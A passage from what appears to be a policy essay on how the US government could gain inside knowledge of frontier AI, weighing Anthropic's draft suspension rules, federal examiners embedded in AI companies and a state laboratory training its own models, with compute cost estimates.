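Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is understandable after the events of June. But Anthropic has drafted rules for its own inspectors, so it should expect others to examine them before adopting them.

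Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. More money would give them capacity, and the government could grant some of them clearances, though that takes time.

*A Safety and Security Framework* avoids the problem of permission by making the embedded evaluators federal officials. A team of examiners would work inside each leading developer, with full access to its facilities and models, and review safeguards as the company built them. The government already stations examiners in large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon stations inspectors in weapons factories. The AI examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

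Placing examiners inside AI companies would improve an AI safety institute's knowledge of the technology more than any other proposal, because the institute could employ the examiners. After a year inside a company, they would know which training runs had failed and why. They would need rules to keep them from becoming too sympathetic to the company or taking a job there. They would be no help with Chinese developers unless China agreed to something similar.

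### A state laboratory that trains frontier models

The other way for a government to get inside knowledge is to build the models itself, as it built the bombs. The closest proposal put before Congress is the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, under which the department would have developed its own AI models, data and computing for science and national security, and assessed the risks of AI. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) puts the cost at $2.4 billion a year for five years and lists the bill as defunct. The bill was meant to improve research and had nothing to do with arms control. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further in one respect, by having the Energy Department prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". A government that nationalised a developer would acquire a frontier laboratory and its staff.

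The laboratory's annual budget of $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 17 training runs of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, if it spent the money on nothing else. This assumes that a rented AI chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, so that each run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. But the threshold dates from 2025 and was meant to be a minimum. If a frontier model now takes ten times as much computing, a single run costs about $1.4 billion, not counting staff, data and failed experiments.

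A government could still afford this sum, which is about two-thirds of Livermore's budget, though 240 times the US centre's. It is less clear that a state laboratory could keep up with the companies. Williams said that the government can no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years, and a laboratory that bought its computers on that schedule would be training models that were years out of date. It would also have to compete with the companies for researchers.

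If it did keep up, it would be the only candidate with both first-hand knowledge and no shareholders. Its scientists could tell a president what a larger training run would add, because they would have done the smaller ones. They could test an inspection method on their own data centre before diplomats proposed it to China. They could also show foreign visitors round, as Los Alamos did in 1992.

The laboratory would very probably also acquire the weapons laboratories' interest in continuing their work. The best recruits would come to train the next model, and the budget would depend on that model being built. If a president asked whether the country could stop at its present level, the director would have persuasive technical reasons for one more training run, some of them correct. China might also see the laboratory as a weapons programme, whatever Washington called it, and start a bigger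 one.

A more modest laboratory would avoid some of this. It could train models well behind the frontier, in families whose members differ only in computing power or data, and publish how their abilities changed. That would help answer the question about cost, which institutes are worst at answering, although extrapolating from small models to the largest would always be risky. The laboratory would not need the newest chips, and a ceiling on the largest training runs would not affect its work. Its director could tell senators that a limit was acceptable without putting the laboratory's future at risk.
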